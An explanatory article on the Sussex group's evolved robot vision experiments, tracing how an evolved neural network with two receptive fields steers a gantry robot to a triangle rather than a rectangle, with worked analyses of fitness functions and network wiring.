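# Evolved robot vision at Sussex: telling a triangle from a rectangle with two receptors

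## How the Sussex robots were evolved

In the early 1990s, Inman Harvey, Phil Husbands and Dave Cliff at the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to produce a small neural network that steered a robot towards a white paper triangle and away from a white paper rectangle. They traced the finished network's wiring and found that it used only two small patches of the camera image, and that their positions made the robot turn until it faced the triangle's sloping edge and then drive towards it.

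The experiment belongs to evolutionary robotics, a field whose researchers breed control systems for robots instead of designing them. A controller is the neural network, together with its sensor settings, that turns a robot's sensory input into motor commands. In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) said they believed they were the first to evolve visually guided controllers in the physical world; their earlier work had used computer simulations.

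### Artificial evolution

Before a robot controller can evolve, the experimenter has to supply an encoding and a fitness function. The encoding represents each controller as a string of symbols, its genotype, which a program can copy and alter. The fitness function is a formula that scores the controller's behaviour, and the score determines how likely the genotype is to reproduce.

A program then makes a population of genotypes, usually at random, and enters a loop. It builds the controller that each genotype specifies, lets that controller drive the robot, and records the score. It picks two parents, giving higher scorers a better chance, and makes offspring by swapping sections of the parents' strings (crossover) and then changing a few symbols at random (mutation). When there are enough offspring, they replace the old population and the loop starts again. Each pass is one generation.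 If the settings are right, scores climb from generation to generation until they level off.

No one specifies how the robot should do its task at any point in this loop. Cliff and Noble (1997), in *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple Visual Machines*, contrast this with ordinary engineering, where the designer of a vision system splits the job into modules and must decide in advance what each module passes to the next (edges, then surfaces, then solid shapes, for example). An evolved controller may or may not contain a stage that corresponds to "shape", and the only way to find out is to examine how it works inside.

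The Sussex group evolved their robots because they thought designing them by hand would soon become too difficult. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) titled one section of *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* "Interesting robots are too difficult to design". In their view, traditional robotics, which separated perception, planning and action, had made only modest progress. Rodney Brooks at MIT instead wired up one complete behaviour at a time, from sensor to motor, and then added further behaviours on top. But each new layer can interact with every existing layer, either directly or through the robot's effect on its surroundings, and the designer has to foresee all these interactions. The number of pairs of layers that could interact rises from 10 with five layers to 190 with twenty.

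People handle complex systems well when they can divide them into nearly separate parts. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) saw no evidence that people are good at designing systems whose parts all affect one another, and they suspected that a robust robot controller would have to be such a system. Systems of this kind had at least arisen through natural evolution, without a designer. Sensors gave the group a further reason to use evolution, because what a robot's eye should sample depends on what the network behind it does, and vice versa. They therefore let the two evolve together.

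This argument is about how the difficulty of design grows, and it is hard to see how the triangle experiment could confirm it. Telling two paper shapes apart is a simple task, and a competent engineer could probably wire up a controller for it in an afternoon. The experiment is still useful because the evolved system is simple enough to analyse.

Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, an introduction for non-specialists, respond to the complaint that evolved controllers will be impossible to understand. They write that there is no evidence for this, and that a robot that works reliably would be a success even if nobody could understand its controller. The group had already suggested in the 1992 paper that people using evolution might not need to analyse how a network works, as long as they can judge the behaviour. They analysed their networks anyway, and everything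 known about the two patches and the sloping edge comes from that analysis.

Cliff and his co-authors evolved neural networks rather than computer programs. Brooks had proposed evolving programs in a high-level language, but they objected that such a language has its designer's preferences built in, which makes some solutions easy to reach and others hard. They wanted the genotype to specify only simple units and the links between them.

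### The gantry robot

Scoring is the slow part of artificial evolution, since every controller in every generation needs several trials. In earlier experiments, the group had simulated a round two-wheeled robot with two light sensors in a circular black-walled arena, and had evolved controllers that took it to the centre. Even that simple scene required ray tracing, a graphics method that follows individual rays of light, and a richer scene would require far more computation. It was also uncertain whether simulated light behaved enough like real light. So the group built a machine that could run trials one after another in a real arena, unattended.

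The robot is a cylinder about 150 mm across. It hangs from an overhead frame, the gantry, whose motors move it in any horizontal direction at up to about 200 mm a second. A camera points straight down at a mirror tilted at 45 degrees, which gives it the horizontal view a robot on the floor would have. Another motor turns the robot's "face" by rotating the mirror in steps of 3.75 degrees, giving 96 possible orientations. A target much narrower than 3.75 degrees could therefore fall between two orientations and be missed, unless the sensor took in a wider angle.

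The controller commands these motors indirectly. It outputs two whole numbers between −2 and 2, the speeds of an imaginary left and right wheel, and the apparatus works out how a two-wheeled robot would move. Forward speed depends on the sum of the numbers and turning speed on their difference. With 2 and 2 the robot goes straight ahead, with 2 and −2 it spins on the spot, and with 2 and 1 it follows a curve. One computer runs the neural network, a second processes the camera image, and a third drives the motors and reads the touch sensors. The scoring program receives the robot's position throughout a trial, but the controller never does.

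Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, describes the gantry as a hardware simulation of a small wheeled robot. The description fits because the robot's physics was partly invented. The gantry took about two seconds to reach full speed in a straight line, but its lightweight mirror turned without this delay. Harvey and his co-authors traced the jerky spinning of many early random controllers to this mismatch, which a real wheeled robot would not have. Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, later evolved controllers for the gantry in a minimal simulation, which models only the few interactions a task needs and makes everything else unreliable.

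The light, though, was real and messy. Fluorescent tubes overhead lit the mostly dark walls and floor unevenly. Individual pixels flickered by up to two units on a scale of 0 to 15 even when the robot stood still. Two thin bolts that held the lower half of the robot showed up as dark bars in the image whenever the mirror faced them. Nobody intended this, but in principle a controller could have used those bars as a cue (a feature of the input on which its behaviour depends) to tell that the robot was facing one of two fixed directions.

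### From an image to a number

The camera produces an image of 64 by 64 pixels fifty times a second. The genotype specifies a few receptive fields, which are circular patches of the camera's view. For each patch, the vision computer averages the brightness of 25 pixels scattered across it. From each patch, the network receives only this average, as a whole number from 0 (dark) to 15 (bright).

A field that lies wholly on white paper gives a high value, and one wholly on dark wall gives a low value. A field that straddles the edge of the paper gives a value in between, which would be much the same whether the edge was upright or sloping, or whether the paper filled the left or right half of the field. Because a single field cannot register shape, any information about a target's outline has to come from differences between fields, or from how their values change as the robot moves.

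Three eight-bit numbers set each field's size and the distance and direction of its centre from the middle of the view. Fields could be up to about 16 degrees across, within a total view of about 60 degrees, and their centres could lie up to about 22 degrees off the camera's axis. The researchers call the number, size and position of the fields the visual morphology. They chose to let it evolve rather than use a fixed grid of sensors, and hoped that the task of telling the triangle from the rectangle would show the merits of doing so.

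### The model neuron

Each unit in the network has two output channels, one excitatory and one inhibitory. The calculation of each output starts from x, the sum of the signals that reach the unit along excitatory links.

The excitatory channel adds a random amount of noise to x, drawn evenly from the range −N to N, and passes the total through a threshold function F:

- F(x) = 0 if x is at or below T1
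- F(x) = (x − T1) / (T2 − T1) if x lies between T1 and T2
- F(x) = 1 if x is at or above T2

The inhibitory channel works as a veto. If the sum of a unit's excitatory inputs exceeds a further threshold, Tv, the unit sends 1.0 along all its inhibitory links, and otherwise it sends 0. A veto sets the receiving unit's excitatory output to zero, regardless of its other inputs.

The published values are N = 0.1, Tv = 0.75, T1 = 0 and T2 = 2. With these values, F halves any input between 0 and 2.

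Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993), in *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, work through the example of a unit from one of their earlier simulated robots, which had the same settings. The unit receives signals of 0.25, 0.1 and 1.0, which add up to 1.35. Without noise, its output is half of that, or 0.675. Noise on a single step can push the sum as low as 1.25 or as high as 1.45, so the output falls between 0.625 and 0.725. Because 1.35 is above 0.75, the unit also sends a veto along its inhibitory links to other units. If another unit vetoes this one, its excitatory output drops to zero.

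In that robot, 0.67 is also the boundary between half speed and full speed for a wheel. Noise kept pushing the output back and forth across this boundary, so the robot alternated between curving and going straight, which suited its task. Husbands and his co-authors doubted that a person would easily have designed a mechanism that used noise in this way.

Halving at every step means that a signal fades as it travels: 1.0 becomes 0.5 after one unit and 0.25 after two. Loops can reverse this. Suppose a unit has several excitatory links back to itself. Leaving the thresholds aside, its output O at each step t is

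O(t) = k × (O(t−1) + noise)

where k is half the number of links. With one link k is 0.5, and whatever noise enters soon dies away. With three links k is 1.5, and small amounts of noise grow until the output reaches its ceiling of 1. To stay at the ceiling through the worst possible noise the unit needs k × (1 − 0.1) to be greater than 1, so k must exceed about 1.11, and three links are enough where two are not. The 1993 analysis estimates that such a unit will almost certainly reach the ceiling within 40 network cycles, which was no longer than one step of the simulated robot's movement. It then acts as a constant source of activity with no input from the sensors at all. Nearly all the successful networks the group had examined by then contained at least one, and it typically supplied the robot's default movement, the thing it does when nothing in particular is in front of it.

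In the gantry experiments, every link had the same strength and delay. Evolution determined how many units there were between input and output, which units connected to which, and by which kind of link.

### The evolutionary settings

A genotype had two parts, which the researchers call chromosomes. The vision chromosome was a string of bits that encoded the receptive fields. The network chromosome was a string of characters that listed each unit with its outgoing links. Its length could change slightly from parent to offspring. Every network had one input unit for each receptive field, four more for the touch sensors, and two output units for each wheel. The difference between the two outputs set that wheel's speed.

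The population size was 30. A controller's chance of breeding fell linearly with its rank. The best was twice as likely to breed as the middle one, and the worst had almost no chance. The best genotype also passed unchanged into the next generation, so it could not be lost by chance. Mutation altered on average 1.0 bit of each vision chromosome and 1.8 bits of each network chromosome.

Each controller had four trials of about 25 seconds, from different starting positions or directions, and the program calculated its score from readings at 20 fixed moments in each trial. A controller scored zero if it still had not moved after a third of a trial. A generation took about an hour and a half, or about three minutes for each controller. According to Jakobi, the whole triangle-and-rectangle task took about 36 hours.

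The researchers used a controller's worst score from the four trials as its fitness. Cliff and his co-authors had used the lowest of eight scores in their simulation work, explaining that the best score, or even the average, can be deceptively high. A controller that only drives straight ahead, for example, scores very well when it happens to start facing the target. Using the worst score removes that advantage, but it doesn't protect against a trick that works from all four starts and fails from another.

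The experimenters intervened more directly at the beginning. Two runs from random populations had made little progress after 15 generations. Harvey and his colleagues thought this was because crossing two unrelated networks nearly always yields a useless one, even when both parents show promise. So they watched the 30 members of a random population, chose by eye one that moved forward and changed how it moved when the white target came into view, and filled the first generation with copies of it. They called this approach "human-directed evolution" and said they had run too few experiments to draw any statistical conclusion about whether it helped.

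Their other large choice was to limit the eye to three receptive fields in these experiments, although the vision hardware could handle up to 256. The vision chromosome encoded each field as three eight-bit numbers, so the whole visual morphology took 72 bits. With three fields, the network never received more than three brightness values at a time from an image of 4,096 pixels. Selection could not have produced a controller with more fields, because no genotype could describe one.

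Harvey and colleagues concluded from the triangle experiment that such tasks are possible with "extremely minimal vision systems and very small networks", and they are right that the controller managed with two fields. But the experimenters had reduced the number of fields from 256 to three before the first trial, in keeping with their policy of starting simple, and evolution only reduced it from three to two.

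## A robot that approached and followed a white target

Before the gantry was ready, the Sussex group used their simulated robot to work out how to analyse evolved networks. The robot moved in an arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. It had six touch sensors (four whiskers and two bumpers) and two light sensors, or photoreceptors, placed symmetrically on either side of its midline. Evolution set the photoreceptors' angle of view and how far they pointed away from straight ahead. Each of these had 16 possible values, giving 256 combinations.

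The robot's first task was to roam the arena without hitting the wall. Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) tried three fitness functions for this task in *Evolving Visually Guided Robots*. One measured only the distance travelled. Another multiplied distance by the total brightness at the photoreceptors, which receive less light near a black wall. The third multiplied distance by a measure of how near the robot stayed to the centre. The function that included brightness produced robots that did not need vision. They ran one motor at full speed with the other off and so moved in tight circles, which took them away from the wall after a bump and kept the brightness high. The other two functions produced robots that steered by vision.

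### Finding the centre of an arena

The group then set a harder task, which was to reach the centre of the arena and stay there. The fitness function was

E = Σ exp(−s × |r(t)|²)

where |r(t)| is the robot's distance from the centre at time step t, and s is a scale factor that makes the score almost nothing near the wall. A step spent exactly at the centre earns 1, so the most a robot could earn in a run of 100 steps was 100. In practice the limit was between 75 and 85, according to Cliff and colleagues, because every run began near the wall and the robot needed time to get to the centre.

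The group evolved eight separate populations of 60 controllers for 100 generations. Each population took about a day on a workstation of the time. In a typical batch of eight, between three and five populations improved only moderately on their random ancestors, and the others came close to the maximum score. In *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) analysed C1 and C2, the best controllers from the two highest-scoring populations. Both drove the robot to the centre and kept it there, C1 by spinning it on the spot and C2 by driving it in small circles.

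### How the group took a network apart

The researchers could not write an equation for what such a network does, because its units respond in kinked, non-linear ways and add noise at every step. They borrowed their approach from neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce animal behaviour.

They began by simplifying the wiring diagram. A unit with no outgoing links cannot affect the robot, so they deleted it and every link into it. Next they recorded every unit's activity while the robot ran, and removed the units that stayed inactive or dealt only with collisions. Many of these were probably leftovers that had been useful to earlier generations. A unit that looks idle may still matter, so their procedure included running the robot again after a deletion to check that it behaved as before. The remaining network is called the active network, and for C1 it contained 11 of the original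 15 units.

The researchers then looked for feedback loops in the active network, including the self-exciting units that set a robot's default movement. They traced the paths from the photoreceptors through these loops to the motors. It helped that they could switch off the noise inside the units, which a biologist cannot do with an animal. C1 worked nearly as well without noise, and its route to the centre separated into distinct phases.

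For C2, the researchers also simplified the links. Every link had a strength of 1, but a unit that receives a signal from one other unit and passes it on halves the signal and delays it by an extra step, so it acts like a slower link with a strength of 0.5. Two parallel links act like one link with a strength of 2. Evolution could not change a link's strength directly, but it could produce the effect of different strengths by adding units and parallel links. Once the researchers had redrawn C2 with these equivalent strengths, they could follow how it worked.

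### What they found in the two networks

C1's photoreceptors pointed 6 degrees to either side of straight ahead. While they received plenty of light, unit 2 was active and vetoed unit 12. When the light dropped, unit 2 became inactive, unit 12 became active, and the robot began to spin.

The light drops when the robot faces a nearby wall and when it reaches the centre of the arena. Near a wall, the spin soon turns the robot away, the light returns, and the robot drives off in a wide curve towards the middle. At the centre, the light drops because the photoreceptors take in more of the dark wall than they do when the robot looks across the arena from its edge. The view there is the same in every direction, so turning does not bring the light back and the robot keeps spinning. Small interruptions from other units make it drift a little as it spins, which improves its chances of passing over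 the exact centre, where the score is highest.

Unit 2 was originally the input unit for one of the whiskers. Once the robot could avoid the walls by vision, the whisker no longer touched anything, and chance mutations had connected unit 2 to the visual pathway.

C2's photoreceptors pointed 60 degrees to either side, but its network used only the right one. The robot drove backwards. When enough light reached the right photoreceptor, unit 1 vetoed unit 15 and the robot turned tightly. Except near the centre, turning reduced the light, so the veto ended and the robot drove straight again. C2 therefore approached the centre in a straight line, interrupted by short turns, and once there it could keep turning.

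C1 turned when the light was low and C2 turned when it was high, but someone who only watched the two robots arrive at the centre would have had little reason to suspect this. Cliff and his co-authors compared it to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species come to behave alike by different means. They also noticed that C1 resembled one of Rodney Brooks's layered designs, with an approach behaviour that overrides a spinning behaviour, though they thought it too early to draw much from the resemblance. C2, like almost all the other networks they had examined, had no structure they could identify.

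### A mistaken conclusion about brightness

In its 1992 analysis, the group treated both controllers as dependent on the proportions of their arena. It believed that each one recognised the centre by a particular level of brightness, which depends on the height of the walls relative to the width of the floor. Both controllers had evolved only in an arena with a radius of 20 units and walls 15 units high.

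The researchers wanted more general controllers, so they evolved eight more populations in arenas whose wall height varied at random between 5 and 40 units from trial to trial. As a control, they ran C1 and C2 in these arenas. C1 got rapidly worse as the walls dropped below 15 units. C2 performed about equally well at every height, and better than the controllers that had evolved with varying walls. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) reported in *General visual robot controller networks via artificial evolution* that they had been mistaken about the use of absolute brightness.

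The researchers needed a more quantitative method to explain C2's success. They described each photoreceptor by two numbers, its distance from the centre of the arena and the angle between its line of sight and the arena's radius. For a given wall height, these numbers determine how much light the receptor receives. The researchers used the brightness values and the behaviour of the network's main feedback loops to calculate which way the robot was most likely to move next. Repeating this for every combination of distance and angle gave them a map of arrows, which the simulated robot's recorded paths followed closely. At every wall height, the arrows led to at least one stable point where the robot would score close to the maximum.

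Cliff and colleagues attributed C2's generality to the noise in the simulation and to their rule of scoring each controller only by its worst run. This can't be the whole explanation, because C1 evolved with the same noise and scoring rule but failed when the walls were low. The episode is also a warning about the method, because the group already had C2's complete wiring diagram when they drew the wrong conclusion. They corrected it only after testing the controller in arenas where it had not evolved.

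### A wide target and a narrow one

The group kept the same kind of network and genetic encoding for the first gantry experiments. They knew how these behaved in simulation and wanted to see whether they would work with a real camera in a real room.

They covered part of one long wall with white paper, 150 cm wide and 22 cm high. The robot began each of its four trials in the same distant corner, facing a different way each time, so that in some trials it started out facing a wall. The fitness function was

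E1 = Y1 + Y2 + … + Y20

where each Y is the robot's distance from the opposite wall at one of 20 moments in the trial. The sooner the robot got across to the papered wall, the higher it scored. The score could only rise during a trial and only the worst trial counted, so the program saved time by ending a trial as soon as it had beaten an earlier one.

After the two random starts failed, the researchers used copies of the controller they had picked by eye, one of only two promising members of the initial random population. Fitness scores could not have identified it, because noise swamped the differences between them. In two runs that began with these copies, very fit controllers appeared in fewer than ten generations. The best turned on the spot until they faced the target, drove straight to it and stopped.

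The group then replaced the wide target with one only 22 cm wide, about two-thirds of the way along the same wall and away from the robot's starting corner. The new fitness function was

E2 = −(d1 + d2 + … + d20)

where each d is the robot's distance from the centre of the target. They started from the twelfth generation of a wide-target run. The controller that had done best with the wide target did very badly with the narrow one, and a different member of the population now came out on top. A likely reason is that E1 gave the same reward for reaching any part of the wall, so a high score did not require accurate aim.

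Within six generations, evolution had produced a controller that reliably steered the robot to the narrow target. Harvey and colleagues tested it from widely varying starting positions and directions, with the target moved, and with smaller or differently shaped targets. It worked in all of these tests, although during evolution the robot had always started from one corner, with one target in one place.

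For comparison, they evolved another population from the same copied controller, using the narrow target and E2 from the beginning. High scorers appeared after 15 generations, but they did much worse on the more general tests. The route by way of the wide target had taken up to 18 generations over both stages, so it was no faster, but it produced a controller that generalised better. The researchers called the result suggestive and said they had too little data to claim statistical significance. They had compared only one run with one other, and an evolutionary run can go well or badly by luck, as the eight arena populations had done.

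### How the tracker worked

The group also tried several of the narrow-target controllers on a moving target. They replaced the paper with a white cylinder of about the same width and pushed it smoothly around the arena. The controller that had done so well in the other tests followed the cylinder, and the group analysed its network to find out how.

Of its three receptive fields, the network used only fields 1 and 2. The robot's movement depended on their brightness as follows.

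| Field 1 | Field 2 | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Turns on the spot, unsteadily |
| Low | Medium high | Drives round in a circle of medium radius |
| Low | Very high | Turns on the spot |
| High | Any value | Drives straight ahead |

The robot's basic behaviour is to turn until something white fills field 1, drive towards it while it stays there, and turn again if the target is lost. When both fields are dark, the robot is facing a dark part of the room, and two linked feedback loops in the network keep it turning. If field 2 becomes very bright while field 1 is still dark, one of the units vetoes itself and the robot turns in the same way. Once field 1 is bright, the robot drives forward, and veto links between the motor signals keep it straight whatever field 2 receives.

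With only this behaviour, the robot would presumably have followed the cylinder in a series of dashes, stopping to turn each time the cylinder slipped out of field 1. Harvey and his co-authors attribute the smooth pursuit to the robot's response to a medium-high value in field 2 while field 1 was dark. These values occur when the cylinder leaves field 1 and partly covers field 2, and the robot then drives in a curve instead of stopping to turn.

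The fitness function had not rewarded the robot for following a moving object, and the researchers were surprised at how well it did. The wiring helps explain this. The network receives only brightness values, which do not distinguish a target that has moved from a robot that has drifted slightly off course. In both cases the target slips out of field 1, and the same correction works as long as the target does not move too fast. The results with smaller and differently shaped targets have a similar explanation, because the controller responds to whether field 1 is bright enough, and paper of many shapes and sizes can make it so.

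### The disconnected touch sensors

The tracker's unsteady turning depended partly on a software error that had switched off all the robot's touch sensors, which the researchers discovered only after the experiments. The error made the wide-target task much harder than they had intended. When the robot ran into a wall, the gantry blocked any further movement into the wall or along it, and the network received no touch signal. The successful controllers therefore had to keep clear of the walls by vision alone.

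The same error turned unit 5, one of the touch-input units, into a source of random signals between 0 and 0.25. An ordinary unit with no input puts out at most 0.05, half of the largest noise value, so unit 5 could be up to five times as noisy. Its output fed into the two linked feedback loops that made the robot turn when it saw nothing white. The robot's evolved way of searching therefore relied on a noise source that existed only because of the error. Harvey and colleagues described the result as a tightly self-regulating system.

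Noise had already become a working part of one of the group's earlier controllers, in the simulated robot that alternated between curving and driving straight, but the researchers had added that noise deliberately. In the tracker, they did not know the noise source existed until they examined what unit 5 was doing in the active network. Selection depended on the robot's score, regardless of whether a feature of the apparatus was intended or accidental. If a mutation connected a noisy unit to the right place and the robot scored better, the connection spread.

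### Chasing reflections

The room's walls were unevenly lit, and every trial in the narrow-target experiment began in the same corner with the target in the same place. A controller could therefore also score well by steering by a bright patch of wall that lay in a useful direction. This would be a shortcut, a rule that scores well under the training conditions by using a cue other than the one the designers intended.

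Several of the evolved controllers used shortcuts of this kind, relying heavily on visual features other than the target. This became obvious only when the researchers changed the conditions. When these robots started from a new position or were tested with the moving cylinder, they tended to chase spots of reflected light on the walls.

The successful tracker also used incidental features of the room. In the task for which it had evolved, the position of field 2 let it use them to turn to the target more quickly. Unlike the light-chasers, it could still find the target when those features were no longer in the same places. A good score in the original task could not show this difference, because both kinds of controller earned one.

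Harvey and colleagues concluded that experimenters must take great care over tasks and environments if they want robust, general behaviour. They were encouraged that a number of their controllers were more general than the fitness function required, but they did not say how many had generalised and how many had chased reflections. Husbands and colleagues described the same experiments to non-specialists in 1997. In their account of the results, they included the narrow target, the new positions and shapes, and the moving cylinder, but left out the failed random starts, the disconnected touch sensors and the robots that chased reflected light.

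## A robot that told a triangle from a rectangle

The tracker drove towards any white object that brightened the right part of its view. For their last gantry experiment, Harvey and colleagues wanted a more selective controller. They fixed two white paper targets to the same wall and scored each controller on how well it approached one but not the other.

One target was a rectangle 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high, roughly the size of a sheet of A4 paper. The other was an isosceles triangle with the same width and height, so neither measurement alone could distinguish them. The triangle had half the area, about 310 square centimetres against 620. At a distance of 1.5 m, a receptive field of the largest permitted size (16 degrees) covers a circle about 42 cm across. If white paper gives a reading of 15 and dark wall gives 0, such a field would give about 7 when centred on the rectangle and about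 3 when centred on the triangle. A controller could therefore have told the targets apart by the amount of white, at least from a known distance, but the one that evolved worked differently.

Each controller had four trials, all starting near the opposite wall. In one trial the robot began directly facing the triangle, and in another directly facing the rectangle. In the other two it began midway between them, once facing the nearby wall and once facing away from it. The group chose these starts to avoid favouring either target.

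The first generation came from the end of the run that had moved from the wide target to the narrow one. Its members had therefore inherited the ability to find something white and drive to it, and selection had to make them selective about which white shape they approached. After about 15 generations, controllers appeared that approached the triangle, but not the rectangle, from all four starts. At 30 controllers and an hour and a half per generation, that is about 450 controllers, 1,800 trials and 22 hours. Along a single line of descent, mutation would alter about 15 bits of the vision chromosome and 27 bits of the network chromosome in that time, if selection removed none of the changes. The vision chromosome had only 72 bits, so the receptive fields could have moved far from where they started.

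### The fitness function

The scoring program took 20 readings in each trial, as before, and added them up:

E3 = Σ (T − P)

T is a reward for being near the triangle and P is a penalty for being near the rectangle. Harvey and colleagues define them as follows:

- T = D1 − d1, or three times that amount if d1 is below a threshold distance
- P = 0, or I − (D2 − d2) if d2 is below the same threshold

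Here d1 and d2 are the robot's distances from the triangle and the rectangle at the moment of the reading. D1 and D2 are the distances of the triangle and the rectangle from the gantry's origin, the fixed point to which the machine returned the robot after a run. I is the distance between the two targets. The researchers give no value for I or the threshold, but they say I is more than twice the threshold, so the bonus zone around the triangle and the penalty zone around the rectangle cannot overlap.

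To illustrate the reward with invented numbers, suppose each target is 250 cm from the origin, the targets are 100 cm apart, and the threshold is 40 cm. A robot 150 cm from the triangle earns 250 − 150 = 100 for that reading. It earns 190 at 60 cm and 209 at 41 cm. At 39 cm it enters the bonus zone and earns 3 × 211 = 633. At 10 cm it earns 720.

Two controllers might both spend the first eight readings crossing the room, averaging 100 points per reading. If one then stops 10 cm from the triangle, it collects 720 points for each of the remaining 12 readings and finishes with 9,440. If the other stops 45 cm away, just outside the zone, it finishes with 3,260. Most of the available score comes from the last few centimetres of the approach and from staying there, so a controller that only wanders towards the triangle gains little.

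The penalty, as printed, does not discourage a robot from approaching the rectangle. With the same invented numbers, a robot 10 cm from the rectangle has P = 100 − (250 − 10) = −140, and subtracting this negative penalty adds 140 points to the reading. P is positive only if the rectangle is closer to the gantry's origin than I + d2. Even then, P equals I − D2 + d2, which gets smaller as d2 gets smaller. Whatever the values of I and D2, a robot inside the penalty zone would therefore lose less, or gain more, by moving closer to the rectangle.

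This contradicts Harvey and his co-authors' statement that the function gives high scores to controllers that approach the triangle and ignore the rectangle. The most likely explanation is a misprint for I − d2, which is always positive inside the zone and grows as the robot approaches, from just over half of I at the zone's edge to almost all of I at the target. Husbands and colleagues print the expression unchanged in 1997, but their passage follows the earlier one nearly word for word, so it doesn't settle whether the expression is a misprint.

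The outcome does not depend much on which version the program used. In the example, a robot standing 10 cm from the rectangle is about 100 cm from the triangle, so T is about 150. Each reading there is worth about 290 points with the printed penalty and about 60 with I − d2. A robot 10 cm from the triangle earns 720 in both cases. Because of the tripled reward, selection would have favoured the triangle even if the penalty had the wrong sign, though a controller that headed for the rectangle would have scored higher than the group intended.

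### How the ten active units worked

The fittest controller used receptive fields 1 and 2 but not field 3, and its active network had ten units. The best controllers in the earlier gantry experiments had relied on one field at a time, but this one depended on the brightness of two fields at the same moment. Using the targets' outlines required two fields, because one field alone cannot register shape.

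Unit 0 receives the signal from field 1, and unit 1 receives the signal from field 2. Three other units drive the wheels. Units 12 and 13 are the positive and negative outputs for the left wheel, and unit 14 is the positive output for the right wheel. When units 12 and 14 are active and unit 13 is inactive, both wheels turn forwards and the robot drives straight. When unit 14 is active and units 12 and 13 are inactive or cancel each other out, only the right wheel turns and the robot rotates.

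The table gives the combinations that Harvey and colleagues describe.

| Field 1 | Field 2 | What happens in the network | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Units 3, 5, 6 and 11 produce a turn without visual input | Turns on the spot |
| High | Low | Unit 0 excites unit 14 | Turns |
| Medium high | Medium high | Units 12 and 13 roughly cancel, and unit 14 is strongly active | Turns |
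| High | High | Unit 0 vetoes unit 4, unit 13 vetoes itself, and only unit 14 stays active | Turns |
| Low | High | Units 12 and 14 are active, with unit 4 as a relay, and a veto silences unit 13 | Drives straight ahead |

The robot turns in four of the five cases. It drives straight ahead only when white paper makes field 2 bright and field 1 is dark.

Unit 4 helps carry the signal from field 2 towards the wheels, and a veto from unit 0 can cut that route. If the brightness scale of 0 to 15 maps onto the network's range of 0 to 1, and nothing else feeds unit 0, then field 1 must read at least 12 to pass the veto threshold of 0.75 and block unit 4. This would explain why the analysis separates "medium high" from "high". The robot turns in both cases, at medium values because two opposing outputs cancel and at high values because vetoes have removed one of those outputs.

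Units 0 to 2 were the inputs for the receptive fields. Units 3 to 6, four of the ten active units, began as touch inputs but now had a role in steering by vision. Three of them belonged to the group that kept the robot turning in the dark, and the fourth was the relay for field 2. A whisker's input unit had evolved a similar use in the simulated controller C1.

### One run from the first turn to the triangle

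In one trial, the robot begins midway between the targets, facing the nearby wall. Both fields are dark, so it turns on the spot in steps of 3.75 degrees. At a distance of 2 m, a target 21 cm wide spans only about 6 degrees, so the robot will turn past it in two or three steps unless signals from the fields stop it.

Suppose the rectangle comes into view first. As the robot turns, field 2 may fall on the white paper while field 1 is still on the dark wall beside it. Only this combination makes the robot move straight, so it stops turning and drives towards the rectangle's edge. Harvey and colleagues report that this happened often. Someone who saw only this part of the run would conclude that the controller had picked the wrong target.

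As the robot gets nearer, the rectangle's width in its view grows from 6 degrees at 2 m to 12 degrees at 1 m and about 24 degrees at 50 cm. The white area spreads outwards until it covers field 1 as well. Both signals then go high, and the robot starts to turn.

The researchers describe this as a rotation towards the triangle, and the robot did end up there, but no signal in the network indicates where the triangle is. When unit 14 alone produces a turn, only the right wheel moves, so the robot always turns the same way, which is left for an ordinary two-wheeled robot. If the triangle were on the other side, the robot would have to turn most of the way round to reach it. The robot turns because its current view no longer makes it go forward, and it keeps turning until another view does.

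When the triangle comes into view, field 2 again falls on white before field 1, and the robot drives forward. The triangle grows in the view just as the rectangle did, field 1 goes high, and the robot begins to turn. But this time a small turn is enough to put field 1 back on the dark wall while field 2 stays on the paper. The robot then drives straight again, usually only slightly off its original path. It can repeat this correction as it gets closer.

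When the robot reached the wall, it either stopped or slowly rotated away from the triangle and looped back to it, depending on its angle of arrival. The robot could stop without the network switching off the motors, because the gantry would have held it against the wall even with both wheels still running forward.

The robot could therefore begin to approach either target from a distance, without first deciding which was the triangle. As it came closer, the rectangle's geometry caused it to break off the approach, while the triangle's geometry allowed it to continue.

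### Why a sloping edge makes a difference

The published analysis attributes this to the layout of the fields relative to the triangle's geometry, but gives no measurements. An idealised example shows how such a layout can work.

In a simplified version, the two fields are points on the wall, one directly above the other. Field 2 is 5 cm above the bottom of the paper, and field 1 is 15 cm above it. As the robot turns, both points slide sideways along the wall together.

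The rectangle's side is upright, so both points cross onto the paper at the same moment, 10.5 cm from its midline. There is no position at which one point is on white and the other on dark. The triangle gets narrower towards the top. At height h, its edge is this far from the midline:

10.5 × (1 − h / 29.5) cm

This gives 8.7 cm at a height of 5 cm and 5.2 cm at a height of 15 cm. The lower point reaches the paper about 3.6 cm before the upper one. Over that distance, field 2 is bright and field 1 is dark, the combination that makes the robot drive forward. The same combination occurs at the other side of the triangle, where the upper point leaves the paper first.

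A robot with this eye would never drive towards an upright rectangle, because it would never meet the right combination. The evolved robot often drove towards one, so its fields must have been offset sideways as well as vertically, or have differed in some other way that let one reach an upright edge before the other.

The example can include a sideways offset, with the upper point trailing the lower one by 2 cm as the pair sweeps across the wall. The pair then passes through the following conditions in order, listed with the distance it travels in each.

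| Target | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Field 2 alone on white, 2.0 cm | Both on white, 19.0 cm | Field 1 alone on white, 2.0 cm |
| Triangle | Field 2 alone on white, 5.6 cm | Both on white, 10.3 cm | Field 2 alone on white, 1.6 cm |

This comes closer to the reported behaviour. The rectangle now has one edge that can attract the robot, though the opening is much narrower than the triangle's. If the robot drives at that edge and gets both points onto the paper, it starts to turn, and the points have to travel up to 19 cm before the first of them, field 2, comes off the other side. Field 1 is then bright and field 2 dark, so the robot keeps turning and leaves the rectangle.

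On the triangle, the two points can travel at most 10.3 cm before the upper one leaves the paper. The lower one is then still on the wide part near the base, and the robot can go forward again. Two points on a slant and one rule about when to drive are enough to produce both the mistaken approach to the rectangle and its correction.

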